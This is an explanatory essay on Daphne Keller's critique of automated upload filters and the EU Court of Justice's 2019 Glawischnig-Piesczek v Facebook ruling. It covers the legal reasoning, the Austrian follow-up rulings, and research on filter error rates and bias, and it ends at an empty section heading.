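# Daphne Keller on automated upload filters and the Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling

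## What was Facebook ordered to filter, and what did the EU court decide?

An upload filter is software that automatically checks users' posts and blocks or removes those it matches to prohibited material. European legislators and courts have argued for years over whether the law may require platforms such as Facebook and YouTube to use such filters. Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform law at Stanford University, argues that legally required filters will remove lawful speech along with the unlawful. Much of her writing about filters concerns one lawsuit, Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland, in which an Austrian politician asked the courts to make Facebook take down insults about her and keep them down. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on the case on 3 October 2019.

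According to Stanford Law School's profile, *Daphne Keller*, Keller was Associate General Counsel at Google until 2015, where she had primary responsibility for the company's search products and advised on individual decisions to remove content. At Stanford she has worked on intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of platforms for what their users post. She is particularly interested in how the interaction of state and private power affects users' free expression. In September 2019 she wrote on Inforrm, a media-law blog, that in lawsuits of this type the person harmed by a post and the platform both appear in court, but the users whose posts a filter might remove do not.

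### What the software does

In December 2019, Keller explained in *The CJEU's new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation* that the most widely used filters were duplicate-detection filters, which look for copies of material that someone has already judged to be prohibited. For an image or video, the platform typically computes a short numerical fingerprint of the file, stores it in a database, and compares it with the fingerprint of each new upload. If the two match closely enough, the software blocks the upload or flags it for an employee to review. Because the fingerprint reflects what the picture looks like and not the file's exact bytes, a good system still recognises an image after someone has cropped or colorized it. Many large platforms use one such tool, PhotoDNA, to find images of child sexual abuse. These filters check only whether an upload resembles a known file, and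 they rely on a person's earlier judgment about whether the original was legal.

Text filters, which search posts for given words or phrases, are simpler and much older. Keller calls them notoriously error-prone because a phrase of two or three words may be an insult in one post and a quotation in another. To her knowledge, no major platform used them to block posts automatically before the ruling, though she thought them useful for deciding which posts employees should review first.

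Neither technique can detect a post that resembles nothing on the list. For that, a platform needs software that classifies new material by what it appears to show or mean, usually a machine-learning model trained on labelled examples. In 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had high expectations for such systems, but several of the AI experts the company had hired warned that the software of the time was very far from being able to interpret the nuances of human communication. The term "upload filter" was also used inconsistently. In the debate over the 2019 Copyright Directive, it generally meant software that detects duplicates. Negotiators on a separate EU law, the Terrorist Content Regulation, were rumoured to use it only for software that classifies unseen material, and to call duplicate detectors "re-upload filters".

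The Austrian case concerned both specific wording and slightly altered versions of it. Filtering them therefore fell somewhere between matching text and judging it, and much of the legal argument was about where between the two it fell.

### The post and the Austrian orders

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), a Facebook user shared an article from the Austrian news site oe24.at on 3 April 2016, headlined "Greens: Minimum income for refugees should stay". The post showed a preview with the headline, a short summary and a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Greens' parliamentary party and was its federal spokesperson. The user added a comment, which anyone on Facebook could read, calling her a *miese Volksverräterin*, a *korrupter Trampel* and a member of a *Faschistenpartei*.

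Keller translates the insults as "lousy traitor", "corrupt oaf" and "fascist party". The first is harsher in German than in English. In *The Contribution of EU Law to the Regulation of Online Speech*, Luc von Danwitz (2020) translates it as "lousy traitor of the people" and notes that German speakers today understand *Volksverräter* mainly as Nazi terminology.

Glawischnig-Piesczek wrote to Facebook on 7 July 2016 asking it to delete the comment, but Facebook left it up. In *European Court Ruling Raises Questions About Policing Speech* (2019), Facebook said the comment did not break its rules because they let people criticise elected officials and their policies.

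She sued, and on 7 December 2016 the Commercial Court in Vienna issued an interim order. Facebook had to stop publishing photographs of her if the accompanying text contained the same assertions, either verbatim or in words of equivalent meaning. The order therefore applied to the combination of picture and text, not to the three insults on their own. It covered photographs because the court relied partly on a provision of Austrian copyright law that protects people against harmful uses of their picture, alongside the civil code's rule on damage to reputation. Facebook responded by blocking the original post for users in Austria.

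On appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Vienna upheld the order for identical allegations but narrowed it for equivalent ones, which Facebook had to act against only when Glawischnig-Piesczek or someone else had brought them to its attention. According to the summary in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, the judges weighed her dignity and reputation against freedom of expression and concluded that the comment went beyond political criticism and aimed to vilify her personally.

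Both sides then went to the Austrian Supreme Court. Its case law already treated such an order as proportionate where a host knew of at least one earlier infringement, since the first infringement showed that others might follow. Von Danwitz stresses that the categories of identical and equivalent content came to the CJEU from the Austrian court, which thought an order covering both was appropriate under national law. The Austrian judges doubted whether EU law allowed it, so in October 2017 they paused the case and put three questions to the CJEU. They asked whether EU law ruled out an order to remove identically worded posts, either worldwide or only in Austria, and either by anyone or only by the original user. They also asked whether the answer held for posts with an equivalent meaning, and whether it held for equivalent posts once the platform had become aware of them.

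### Articles 14 and 15 of the eCommerce Directive

The law in question was the eCommerce Directive of 2000. Article 14 protects a company from liability for material it stores for its users if it either does not know of the illegal content (and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent) or acts quickly to remove or block the content once it does know. Article 14(3) still allows a court to issue an injunction requiring the host to end or prevent an infringement, even if the host owes no damages.

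Article 15 limits what a court may put in such an order. It bars Member States from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor the information they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Recital 47, in the directive's explanatory preamble, adds that the ban does not cover monitoring obligations "in a specific case".

The directive does not define either term, and the parties' disagreement is understandable. To catch every copy of a comment, Facebook has to check every post. This checking could be called general, because the software examines everybody's posts, or specific, because it looks for one comment.

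### The Advocate General's opinion

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the CJEU, delivered a non-binding opinion on 4 June 2019, before the judges ruled. He thought a general monitoring duty would breach Article 15. He also reasoned, as The IPKat reported in *The internet's not written in pencil, it's written in ink* (2019), that a host under such a duty would no longer be a "technical, automatic and passive" intermediary and could lose the protection of Article 14. In his view, a monitoring duty could count as specific if it was limited in subject and duration, but a permanent duty was hard to reconcile with the idea of a specific case.

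He concluded that a court could order Facebook to search all users' posts for content identical to what the court had found illegal. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-18/18* (2019), he reasoned that finding identical text does not require sophisticated techniques that might be an extraordinary burden, and that people can copy material online so easily that a narrower search would not protect the victim. For equivalent content, he allowed a search only of posts by the user who had published the original. He argued that extending that search to everyone would require costly solutions that "would lead to censorship" and would likely result in a systematic restriction of free expression.

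Szpunar thought a court could also order Facebook to remove equivalent posts by other users once Glawischnig-Piesczek or someone else had pointed them out, because acting on a notice involves no general monitoring. The appeal court in Vienna had made much the same distinction.

### The judgment

Four months later, the judges accepted the Advocate General's answer on identical content but rejected his limit on equivalent content and added a limit of their own. As is usual in such references, they ruled that the directive "does not preclude" certain orders. The CJEU did not itself order Facebook to do anything, and left the Austrian courts to decide the dispute.

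The judges started with Article 18 of the directive, which requires Member States to provide court actions that can quickly end "any" alleged infringement and prevent "any" further harm. They took this to give national law particularly wide discretion over courts' powers. They also observed that Facebook had known of the comment and had not acted promptly.

On identical posts, the EU court held that a particular post can be a specific case if a competent court has examined its content and declared it illegal. Information moves quickly between social network users, so the judges saw "a genuine risk" that another user would reproduce and share that content. A national court may therefore require the host to remove or block identical content, whoever posted it. The judges added that, because the content is identical, searching for it is not general monitoring.

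The court reasoned that a defamatory statement is illegal because of the message it conveys, and that its exact wording is secondary. If an order covered only the exact words, anyone could get round it with a small change, and the victim might have to sue repeatedly. The order therefore has to cover equivalent posts, which are worded slightly differently but carry essentially the same message. To take an invented example, a post that called Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt clod" instead of a "corrupt oaf" would presumably count as equivalent, but one accusing her party of authoritarian habits presumably would not, since the judges had in mind content that "diverges very little" from the original.

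The judges also limited such orders, holding that protecting a person's reputation does not justify an excessive burden on the host, because the directive is meant to balance the interests at stake. The injunction must therefore specify what the host is to look for. The judges gave as examples the name of the person concerned, the circumstances in which the court found the infringement, and content equivalent to what it declared illegal. A reworded post falls within the order only if the host can recognise it without making "an independent assessment" of its content, so an order would go too far if someone at Facebook had to judge whether a reworded post was still defamatory. The judges thought the burden acceptable within those limits, since a host can use "automated search tools and technologies".

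Szpunar would have limited the search for near-copies of the comment to posts by its original author, but the judges limited it by the contents of the order instead. An Austrian court could now have Facebook look for near-copies in every user's posts, provided that software could find them without anyone at the company making a fresh legal judgment. The judges addressed Szpunar's concern about cost by referring to automated tools, but they gave no reasoning on his concern about censorship. They also did not examine the order under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, an omission that became one of Keller's main complaints. They found it unnecessary to answer the third question, about equivalent posts that a platform already knows about.

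### Worldwide removal

The judges held in a few lines that the directive sets no territorial limit on injunctions, so it does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order takes due account of international law.

Szpunar had read the directive the same way, but he warned that national laws on privacy and reputation differ. He advised courts to limit the effects of their orders abroad as far as possible, if necessary by geo-blocking, which hides a post only from users in certain countries. The judgment does not repeat that advice. Dan Svantesson, an Australian law professor who wrote an expert opinion for Facebook in the case and had a grant from the company, welcomed the warning but found the reasoning around it inconsistent. Svantesson (2019) pointed out in *Grading AG Szpunar's Opinion in Case C-18/18* that, in a parallel case about Google, Szpunar had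 justified removal across the EU on the ground that the EU had harmonised the relevant law. The EU had not harmonised defamation law, yet here Szpunar accepted that an order could in principle reach the whole world.

The case then returned to Vienna. In separate proceedings in March 2020, the Austrian Supreme Court (2020) had interpreted the CJEU's standard to require that a post match the core of the illegal content, and that the match be plain to a layperson at first glance or detectable by technical means such as filter software. On 15 September 2020, it ruled for Glawischnig-Piesczek, holding that the order was specific enough and did not place a disproportionate duty to monitor on Facebook. The judges did not have to decide whether to limit the order to Austria. Facebook had first asked for that limit on appeal, the appeal court had refused, and Facebook did not raise the issue again,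 so the order applied worldwide.

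## Why did Keller think the opinion and the ruling were wrong?

Keller set out her case in a white paper, *Dolphins in the Net*, which Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published in September 2019, a month before the judgment. The title refers to fishing nets that trap dolphins along with the intended catch. In her summary for Inforrm, the dolphins are lawful posts that an automated system wrongly classifies as illegal and erases. Her argument concerns the other people whose posts Facebook would remove while searching for copies of the comment about Glawischnig-Piesczek, so it does not depend on whether that comment deserved protection.

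The paper responded to Szpunar's opinion. Keller wrote about the case again in December 2019, after the judges had ruled, and in a May 2020 journal article.

### What would the filter look for?

Szpunar and the judges approved a search without describing the software that would carry it out. Keller pointed out that the order could mean any of several filters, each of which would make different mistakes.

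The crudest filter would block the three phrases wherever they appeared, including in many posts that had nothing to do with Glawischnig-Piesczek. It would remove news reports about the lawsuit, arguments about actual fascist parties, and teasing between friends. It would also miss many posts that used synonyms or misspellings.

A second filter would block the phrases only when they appear with a picture of Glawischnig-Piesczek. This is close to what the Vienna courts ordered, and Keller expected it to make fewer mistakes. But to identify her, Facebook would have to run facial recognition on other users' pictures, including pictures of people who have never had an account. The filter would still block some lawful posts, such as a news report that shows her portrait and quotes the insults. It would also miss insulting posts that named her but had no picture.

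Keller also mentioned a filter that blocks re-shares of the entire original post, an option nobody in the case had discussed. Most of the lawful posts it might block would be from people who shared the comment to report or condemn it. But the filter would not catch anyone who retyped the insults, and the judges wanted to stop that kind of evasion.

The judges' examples of what an order should specify include the name of the person concerned, which points towards another design: a filter that looks for her name near the insults. This filter would not need facial recognition, but it would still remove the news report.

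Keller thought the filter's design mattered because a court has to decide whether an order is proportionate, and it cannot do so without knowing what the filter will remove. She asked whether a judge must first establish that the banned material would be illegal in every new context, and how to weigh the claimant's benefit against the rights of unknown future users. Even that benefit is uncertain, because a clumsy filter that conspicuously removed innocent posts could draw fresh attention to the insults. On Inforrm, she also questioned what she took to be Szpunar's assumption that most of the posts a filter caught would be illegal.

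Von Danwitz, who defends the judgment, replies that Keller misunderstands "identical". In his view, a post is identical only if it repeats the words and also commits the same infringement, so the order does not cover a joke, a news story or an academic article that uses the phrases. This is a sensible account of what Facebook must legally remove, but Facebook could still remove such posts in practice if it relied on a text filter. A filter only compares words, so a person would have to check whether each post commits the infringement.

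### How close must a match be?

On the day of the judgment, Keller called it a "worst case scenario". She thought the judges wanted machines to detect the meaning of posts. There was some support for that reading, because the judges emphasized a statement's message over its wording.

By December Keller had settled on a narrower interpretation, based on the judges' ban on independent assessment. She concluded that a machine must be able to carry out the order reliably without human supervision, and that this "largely collapses the difference" between equivalent and identical content. On this reading, an order would cover a post calling Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt clod" only if the court had specified that variation closely enough for software to find it. A court also could not order Facebook to look for new defamatory statements about Glawischnig-Piesczek that no judge had seen.

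Von Danwitz, who defends the ruling, gives "equivalent" a wider meaning than its critic does. He takes it to cover any statement with the same features that made the original illegal. He concedes that the judges did not define the word clearly, but says national courts must explain what was unlawful about the first post. In his view, a platform can ask for clarification if the explanation is poor, and any post it has doubts about falls outside the order. *Monitoring duties of platform operators* (2019), a commentary published soon after the judgment, also noted that national courts would have to define equivalence, but left open how they would do so.

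Keller's December reading fits the judges' limit better, because a company can hardly apply a court's reasons to a new sentence without making some judgment of its own. But if she is right, the ruling is less far-reaching than she first feared. It also offers less protection to people in Glawischnig-Piesczek's position, because their attackers can get around it by using words that the court did not anticipate.

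### Can a court order people to check the software?

After the judgment, Keller objected most strongly that courts could now order a filter but not human review to correct its mistakes. She reasoned that, under the judges' own test, an order to search for equivalent posts avoids being general monitoring only if the platform can follow it without an independent assessment. An employee who opens a flagged post to see whether the writer is insulting Glawischnig-Piesczek or reporting on her lawsuit is assessing its content. A court could therefore require the software alone, but would break Article 15 if it also required this check.

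The platform could still check posts voluntarily. But Keller thought the problem might extend to appeals, because a user who complains about a removal is asking an employee to review the filter's result. She had already drawn a similar conclusion from Szpunar's opinion, writing on Inforrm that allowing filters but not human review would sound "very backwards" to anyone who had followed the policy debate, in which even supporters of filters widely accepted that people needed to correct them. The European Commission had urged platforms in 2018 to use both filters and human review.

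Keller thought that filtering without human review conflicted with the EU Charter. In an earlier case, SABAM v Netlog, the CJEU had warned that a filter might fail to distinguish lawful from unlawful content and so block lawful communications. Besides free expression, Keller cited the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, since a platform that deletes a post is in effect deciding a legal question about its author. Automatic scanning also affects privacy and data protection, even when the filter makes no mistakes. She accepted that human reviewers may simply approve a machine's decisions, but thought a flawed filter with no review was plainly worse. She calculated that an error rate of 0.1% would mean 720,000 wrong decisions a day on Facebook.

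If courts cannot order human review, they can lawfully order only filters that protect users' rights without it. Keller thought such a filter would need to be technically accurate and target only material that is unlawful in every context. Child sexual abuse material meets the second condition in many countries. Extremist videos often do not, because journalists, scholars, human rights archives and opponents of violence reuse them lawfully. Insults aimed at a politician are even less suitable for filtering, because anyone reporting on or debating the case may need to repeat them.

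Von Danwitz disputes the first step in this reasoning. He reads the ban on independent assessment as limiting which posts an order can cover, not who may review them. On his reading, a court may not make Facebook decide for itself whether a new statement is illegal, but it may make Facebook apply the court's criteria, using either people or machines. He finds nothing in the judgment to suggest that human correction of a filter would be a problem.

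The texts allow both views. In the passage that Keller emphasises, the judges say that no independent assessment is needed "since" the host has automated tools, which seems to make what a court may order depend on what software can do. According to the CJEU's press release (2019), however, the order requires no independent assessment, and "thus" the host may use automated tools. Von Danwitz understands the ruling this way. His reading also suggests a practical solution, in which a court writes exceptions for news reports or quotations into the order and has employees apply them.

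But even on his account, no court has to do this. He acknowledges that platforms may choose filters alone because they are cheaper, and argues that judges should not weaken a victim's protection because a company might pick poor tools. That is a fair answer to a complaint from Facebook, but Keller was complaining on behalf of users whose lawful posts are removed, and it does not help them.

### Would a platform that checks posts lose its legal protection?

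Szpunar had warned that general monitoring could make a host lose its immunity under Article 14. Keller also argued on Inforrm that, by the same reasoning, a platform might lose immunity if it voluntarily reviewed its filters' decisions, because its employees would then know what its users had posted. Even ordinary notice and takedown, in which a platform acts on complaints, might have the same effect. If an inaccurate or malicious complaint were enough to end a platform's immunity, the platform would be safest deleting every post that drew a complaint.

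Szpunar had not proposed this. Keller inferred it from his reasoning and worded it cautiously. The judges did not adopt that reasoning, so her objection is a good one against the opinion but does not count against the ruling. In December she credited the judges with avoiding a "dangerous implication". Von Danwitz agrees with her on the substance. He argues that looking for one specified kind of content does not give a host the "actual knowledge" of illegality that would end its immunity, and the CJEU had already held in a case about Google that using algorithms to organise and display content did not end it either.

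### Who spoke for the users?

According to Keller, the CJEU decided the case on briefs from the two parties and several government bodies, and no civil society group intervened on behalf of the people whose posts a filter might remove. Facebook was resisting the order, but Keller thought its interests differed too much from its users' for it to defend them well. The company depends on automated content analysis to sell advertising and was counting heavily on AI for future moderation, so it had little reason to tell judges how badly such software can fail.

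Facebook was even less likely to raise data protection, because platforms were defending their own scanning of users' content before regulators and in other courts. As far as Keller could tell, nobody briefed the judges on it, although the CJEU had earlier treated filtering as a burden on the right to data protection and one version of the Austrian order seemed to require facial recognition. She urged experts and public interest groups to intervene in such cases.

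Von Danwitz answers that the eCommerce Directive deals only with content that is already illegal, and that the author of an illegal post has no interest to protect under it. This doesn't address the people Keller was writing about, whose lawful posts the filter blocks by mistake.

Von Danwitz has a better argument about why the judges did not discuss free expression under the Charter. The Charter binds Member States only when they are implementing EU law, and the EU has left defamation law to its members. On this view, Austrian judges had to protect speech under their own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, and the only Charter right that might have been relevant before the CJEU was Facebook's freedom to conduct a business. This is disputable because, as von Danwitz himself explains, the CJEU held in Åkerberg Fransson that the Charter applies wherever EU law applies,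 and the Austrian court had asked about Article 15, which is EU law. But if he is right, the CJEU judges were respecting a limit on their powers, and the duty to consider other users fell to the Austrian courts.

### Did the judges depart from earlier cases?

Keller also criticised the judges for changing the meaning of "general" monitoring without saying so. In L'Oréal v eBay, a case about trademark infringement by sellers on eBay, the CJEU had said that a court could not require a platform to carry out "active monitoring of all the data of each of its customers", but could order narrower steps, such as closing a particular seller's account. In Tommy Hilfiger v Delta Center, the CJEU again rejected "general and permanent oversight" of all customers, but allowed measures to stop the same customers from repeating the same kind of infringement.

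In both earlier rulings, it mattered whose activity the company had to watch. The judges in Glawischnig-Piesczek focused instead on what the company had to search for, and Keller noted that they did not cite or discuss the earlier rulings.

Those who support the result largely accept her description of the change. Von Danwitz agrees that the judges dropped the requirement in L'Oréal that the same person commit the later infringement. He thinks this is right for a social network, where the next person to post an insult has often copied it. He adds that the CJEU had never laid down a complete test for general monitoring. Another Advocate General, Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, took a similar view in a copyright case in 2021. *On the necessity of filtering online content and its limitations* (2021), on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, reported that he treated the Austrian case as a change in the case law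 and argued that what counts is the content a platform searches for, not how much data it searches through.

Keller was right that the law had changed and that the judges should have explained why, but this doesn't make the new test worse than the old one. If checking every user's posts always counted as general monitoring, no court could order a platform to stop strangers from reposting a defamatory statement. Her objections about lawful posts and human review are stronger, because they apply even if one accepts the new test.

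### What the Austrian Supreme Court decided

When Keller's journal article appeared, the CJEU had finished with the case and left the unanswered questions to national judges. Keller (2020), in *Facebook Filters, Fundamental Rights, and the CJEU’s Glawischnig-Piesczek Ruling*, addressed those judges directly. She still thought the limit on independent assessment would make it difficult to write an order that satisfied both Article 15 and fundamental rights. She added a list of rights that courts should consider before ordering a platform to monitor its users, including procedural points for cases that affect people who are not in court.

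The Austrian Supreme Court had by then applied the CJEU's ruling for the first time, in a dispute between Facebook and the public broadcaster ORF. A politician from the right-wing FPÖ had posted an ORF photograph of a news presenter, added a Pinocchio figure, and written that ORF was a place where lies become news. In March 2020 the court upheld an order that covered altered versions of the picture and similar allegations, whoever posted them. Brüß (2020), in *Austria’s highest civil court applies CJEU Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling*, reports that the court did not think the CJEU's mention of automated tools limited Facebook's duty. The court's first-glance test for matching posts comes from this ruling.

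Rainer Schultes, a lawyer commenting in Wolters Kluwer's *Austrian Supreme Court*, inferred that Facebook might have to use people where no suitable software existed, though they would not need to be qualified lawyers. This is some evidence against Keller's prediction, since the Austrian judges evidently did not think human involvement was prohibited. But the people in Schultes's example would be looking for further posts to remove. Keller wanted people to restore posts that software had removed by mistake, which the ORF ruling did not require.

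When the court decided Glawischnig-Piesczek's own case that September, it restored the trial court's order, which matches the design Keller had described that pairs the phrases with a picture. The judges found the order specific and proportionate, and held that it required no autonomous examination by Facebook. The Austrian Supreme Court's *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist*, an English summary of the ruling, does not address how Facebook should recognise her in a photograph or how many lawful posts a filter might remove. It discusses proportionality in terms of the burden on Facebook, which does not answer Keller's main questions.

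The court's reasons for finding the comment illegal also show how much could depend on context. The judges treated the insults as value judgments, and stressed that the author had not alleged any concrete conduct that could be proved true. On that reasoning, a post that called a politician corrupt and set out the evidence might well be lawful. A filter that looked for "corrupt" beside her picture would remove both posts. Even the Austrian judges disagreed on how to classify the words, with the trial court treating the accusation of fascism as a statement of fact.

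The order also may not apply worldwide, even though the title of the court's summary suggests that it does. Matthias Kettemann and three co-authors argue in Verfassungsblog's *No “Censor for the World”* (2020) that it applies only in Austria. Under Austrian case law, a claimant must expressly ask for protection abroad, and they say that Glawischnig-Piesczek never did. In their view, the Supreme Court left the matter open. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, and they expected the question of territory to come up again in the main proceedings.

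## How often do filters make mistakes, and what is her evidence?

The Austrian courts upheld an order against Facebook without estimating how many lawful posts a filter would remove. Keller expects the number to be large. Her evidence covers software that looks for copies, software that classifies language, and the complaints that copyright owners send to platforms. An error rate for one of these is a poor guide to the others.

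### Technical errors and legal errors

In December 2019, Keller distinguished two kinds of error a duplicate-detection filter can make. A technical error is a mistake about whether one file is a copy of another. A legal error occurs when the filter correctly identifies a copy, but the copy is lawful in its new setting, as it may be in a news report or a parody.

Crude software makes technical errors that anyone can spot. An agent of Columbia Pictures once asked the video site Vimeo to take down numerous films just because their titles contained the word "pixels". One of them was the short film that had inspired the studio's *Pixels*. Keller and the law professor Annemarie Bridy gave this example in a filing. Keller reproduced part of the filing in a 2017 blog post, *Problems with Filters in the European Commission's Platforms Proposal*, which criticised the Commission's plans for tackling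 illegal content.

Her main point against the Commission concerned legal errors. A filter cannot distinguish ISIS's use of Syrian war footage from human rights advocates' use of the same footage. Groups such as the Syrian Archive preserve videos of that war as evidence of possible crimes, so they need to keep material that a filter for extremist videos would look for. She also gave a more everyday example of someone using a picture from a car advertisement to criticise the manufacturer. The Commission had written that automatic "stay-down" procedures, which keep removed material from returning, should allow for context-dependent exceptions. Keller replied that they cannot do so "by definition".

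Better engineering reduces technical errors but not legal ones. A perfect matching program would still remove the archive's copy of a war video, and a vendor measuring its accuracy would count that removal as a success. Keller also cites two companies that have good reason to praise their own software, Facebook and Audible Magic, which sells copyright filters to platforms. Both acknowledged that their systems recognise copies and do not assess context.

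### What an error rate of 0.1% would mean

Keller's figure of 720,000 wrong decisions a day assumes that a filter checks every comment on Facebook and gets 0.1% of them wrong. Users were posting more than half a million comments a minute, so that comes to 500 mistakes a minute. The 0.1% rate is hypothetical and not based on measurements of a real filter. She chose it to show how many mistakes a small error rate produces at Facebook's scale.

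Her calculation gives the number of mistakes but not the number of correct removals, which depends on how common prohibited posts are. As a hypothetical example, if 7,200 of a day's 720 million posts were prohibited, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful posts would flag 7,128 prohibited posts and about 720,000 lawful ones. Only about 1% of its flags would be correct, even though it would classify about 99.9% of all posts correctly. If 7.2 million posts were prohibited instead, about 91% of its flags would be correct. A filter that works tolerably against spam, which is common, could therefore be useless against posts as rare as insults to one politician.

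A filter that looks for exact copies may err far less often than this. It computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Two different files almost never share a code, so a holiday photograph has practically no chance of matching a banned video. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are legal errors. In another invented example, if users uploaded a banned video 1,000 times in a day and 50 of those uploads came from human rights archives, the filter would be wrong about 50 posts in 720 million. A platform could truthfully report an error rate of seven millionths of 1%, while its critics could truthfully report that one removal in 20 was a mistake.

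Exact matching is also easy to evade. Engstrom and Feamster (2017) explain in *The Limits of Filtering* that shortening a song by a fraction of a second changes its hash. Large platforms therefore prefer fingerprints, which tolerate small changes, but the more variation a program allows, the more likely it is to match things that are not copies. Keller and Bridy cite a user's report of hundreds or thousands of wrong matches for classical recordings on YouTube, whose Content ID system checks uploads against fingerprints of copyrighted works. These mistakes are understandable, since two orchestras playing the same symphony can sound much alike.

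Keller cited Engstrom and Feamster's report in her 2017 post. Feamster was a computer scientist at Princeton, and Engstrom worked for Engine, a group that represents start-ups. Start-ups have an interest in avoiding the cost of filters. Because most vendors keep their methods secret, the two examined Echoprint, an open-source program that identifies music from the timing of beats in different frequency bands. Its designers tested it with a database of 30 million audio files and reported an error rate of 1 to 2%. Engstrom and Feamster treat this as a false-positive rate and compare it with spam filters, where email providers consider a rate above about 0.1% too high. But the designers' figure also includes songs that the program failed to recognise, so the rate of false matches was presumably lower. The figure is useful evidence that 0.1% was not an absurdly pessimistic assumption for fingerprinting,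 but it can't be applied to Facebook's or YouTube's software.

### Mistakes in copyright complaints

Researchers have much better data on copyright complaints, because Google and some other companies deposit theirs in Lumen, a public archive at Harvard. *Facts and Where to Find Them*, Keller and Leerssen's survey of research on content moderation, draws mainly on a 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, who reviewed requests to remove about 4,000 web addresses from Google's search results. In web search, 28% of requests raised legal questions, and 4.2% seemed to be plain mistakes, aimed at material unrelated to the complaint. Google received more than 108 million requests in the six months studied, so 4.2% would be about 4.5 million. In one case, software used on behalf of the musician Usher sent Google a request to remove a film of Edgar Allan Poe's *The Fall of the House of Usher*.

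For image search, the researchers found 38% of requests questionable, or 70% if they included the many improper requests from one person. Critics disputed how the study classified requests, partly because the law is unclear in many cases. Keller and others defended the study.

Complainants made these mistakes, and a platform's own filter might make more or fewer. The study is still relevant because copyright owners also relied on automated searches, and because a copyright filter looks for whatever the owners tell it to. If an owner claims a work it does not own, the filter will remove lawful uploads even if its matching is flawless.

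### Software that classifies language

Copyright filters compare files, whereas a filter for insults or hate speech has to interpret language. Duarte, Llanso and Loup (2018), in *Mixed Messages?*, reviewed research on such software for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. In *Dolphins in the Net*, Keller cites the review as putting the software's accuracy at 70 to 80%. At 80%, a filter that judged every Facebook comment would be wrong 144 million times a day. No platform would let such a filter delete posts unattended. The percentage also doesn't apply directly to an ordinary feed, because researchers usually test classifiers on collections that contain much more abuse.

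CDT also warned that a classifier may perform well on text like its training data but badly on other text, and that accurate classification is impossible when the targeted speech is vaguely defined. It considered human review of flagged posts essential to avoid excessive removals.

Keller argues that the mistakes also affect some groups of users more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for toxicity, and found that the labels correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on these labels reproduced the pattern, and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in that dialect or came from users who identified themselves as African American. Part of the problem lay with the annotators, who were significantly less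 likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the same kind of bias in all five. The problem extends beyond dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

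This is good evidence about software that scores language, but it has little bearing on duplicate-detection filters, the main subject of the European debate at the time, because a program that compares video fingerprints does not assess dialect. Such a filter could still burden some groups more than others if its list of banned files was concentrated on material those groups were likely to discuss. Keller raises this concern about the effect of anti-terrorism filters on religious and ethnic minorities, but she presents it as a risk and does not measure it.

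### Do reviewers and appeals correct the mistakes?

Keller wants people to check filters' decisions, though she accepts that these reviewers may simply rubber-stamp them. Even an attentive employee may not be able to tell whether an upload was authorised. In the lawsuit between the media company Viacom and YouTube, Viacom's list of infringing videos included many that its own marketing department had uploaded. Keller and Bridy reasoned that if a copyright owner could not tell which uses of its works it had authorised, a platform's staff were unlikely to. They also expected employees to remove anything doubtful, since a platform risks liability for leaving material up but usually not for removing it.

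The 2016 study of copyright complaints supports that expectation. According to Keller and Leerssen, many smaller companies told the researchers that they removed material even when they were unsure whether the complaint was valid. Some large platforms accepted most automated complaints without any human review.

Appeals seem to correct even less. In 2013, the Motion Picture Association of America reported that its members had complained about 25,235,151 web addresses and that users had formally contested eight of those complaints. Platforms typically report that users contest well under 1% of copyright removals. A low rate could mean that nearly all the complaints were justified, and film studios may well be more careful than the average complainant. But even at a tenth of the rate of plain mistakes that Urban and colleagues found, the studios would have made about 106,000. Keller and Leerssen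 have good grounds to conclude that wrongful removals go unchallenged, although the figures come from American copyright law, and an easier procedure might draw more appeals.

### Why the true rates are unknown

None of this gives the error rate of a filter on a major platform, and Keller does not claim to know it. Keller and Leerssen explain that outsiders usually cannot check whether a platform was right to remove something, because they cannot see what was removed. Filters make checking even harder. A researcher can often open a page that someone has complained about to Google, but a post that a filter blocks at upload never has a public address.

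Keller does not think the statistics that platforms publish settle how often filters make mistakes. She is concerned that companies have little incentive to expose the faults of their own software, including in the numbers they choose to report. In 2019, for example, Facebook reported that machines had found at least 98% of the content it classed as terrorist propaganda. That percentage measures how often software found such content before a user reported it, not how much of the content was lawful. Keller notes that it also does not show how much of the content was found by simple duplicate detection.

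Official statistics can have the same weakness. Under a European code of conduct on hate speech, expert organisations flag posts to platforms, and the Commission counts how many the platforms remove. When the share rose from 28% to 59%, the Commission called it important progress. Keller and Leerssen point out that the figures measure only how often the platforms and the organisations agreed. Even a legal duty to report may not help much if companies can decide what to count. In the second half of 2018, YouTube reported German complaints about more than 250,000 items, while Facebook reported complaints about 1,048, probably because its complaint form was harder to find. German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting.

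The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. If a platform counts as errors only the removals it reversed after a complaint, its error rate leaves out everyone who did not complain, and the American copyright figures suggest that this could be almost everyone. YouTube's figures on Content ID disputes have the same gap. It would be better for independent reviewers to judge a random sample of what a filter blocked and a sample of what it let through. Regulators can also test the software directly, as Ofcom, the British regulator, did with several common hate-speech classifiers for *Evaluation in Online Safety*.

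### Software that reads context

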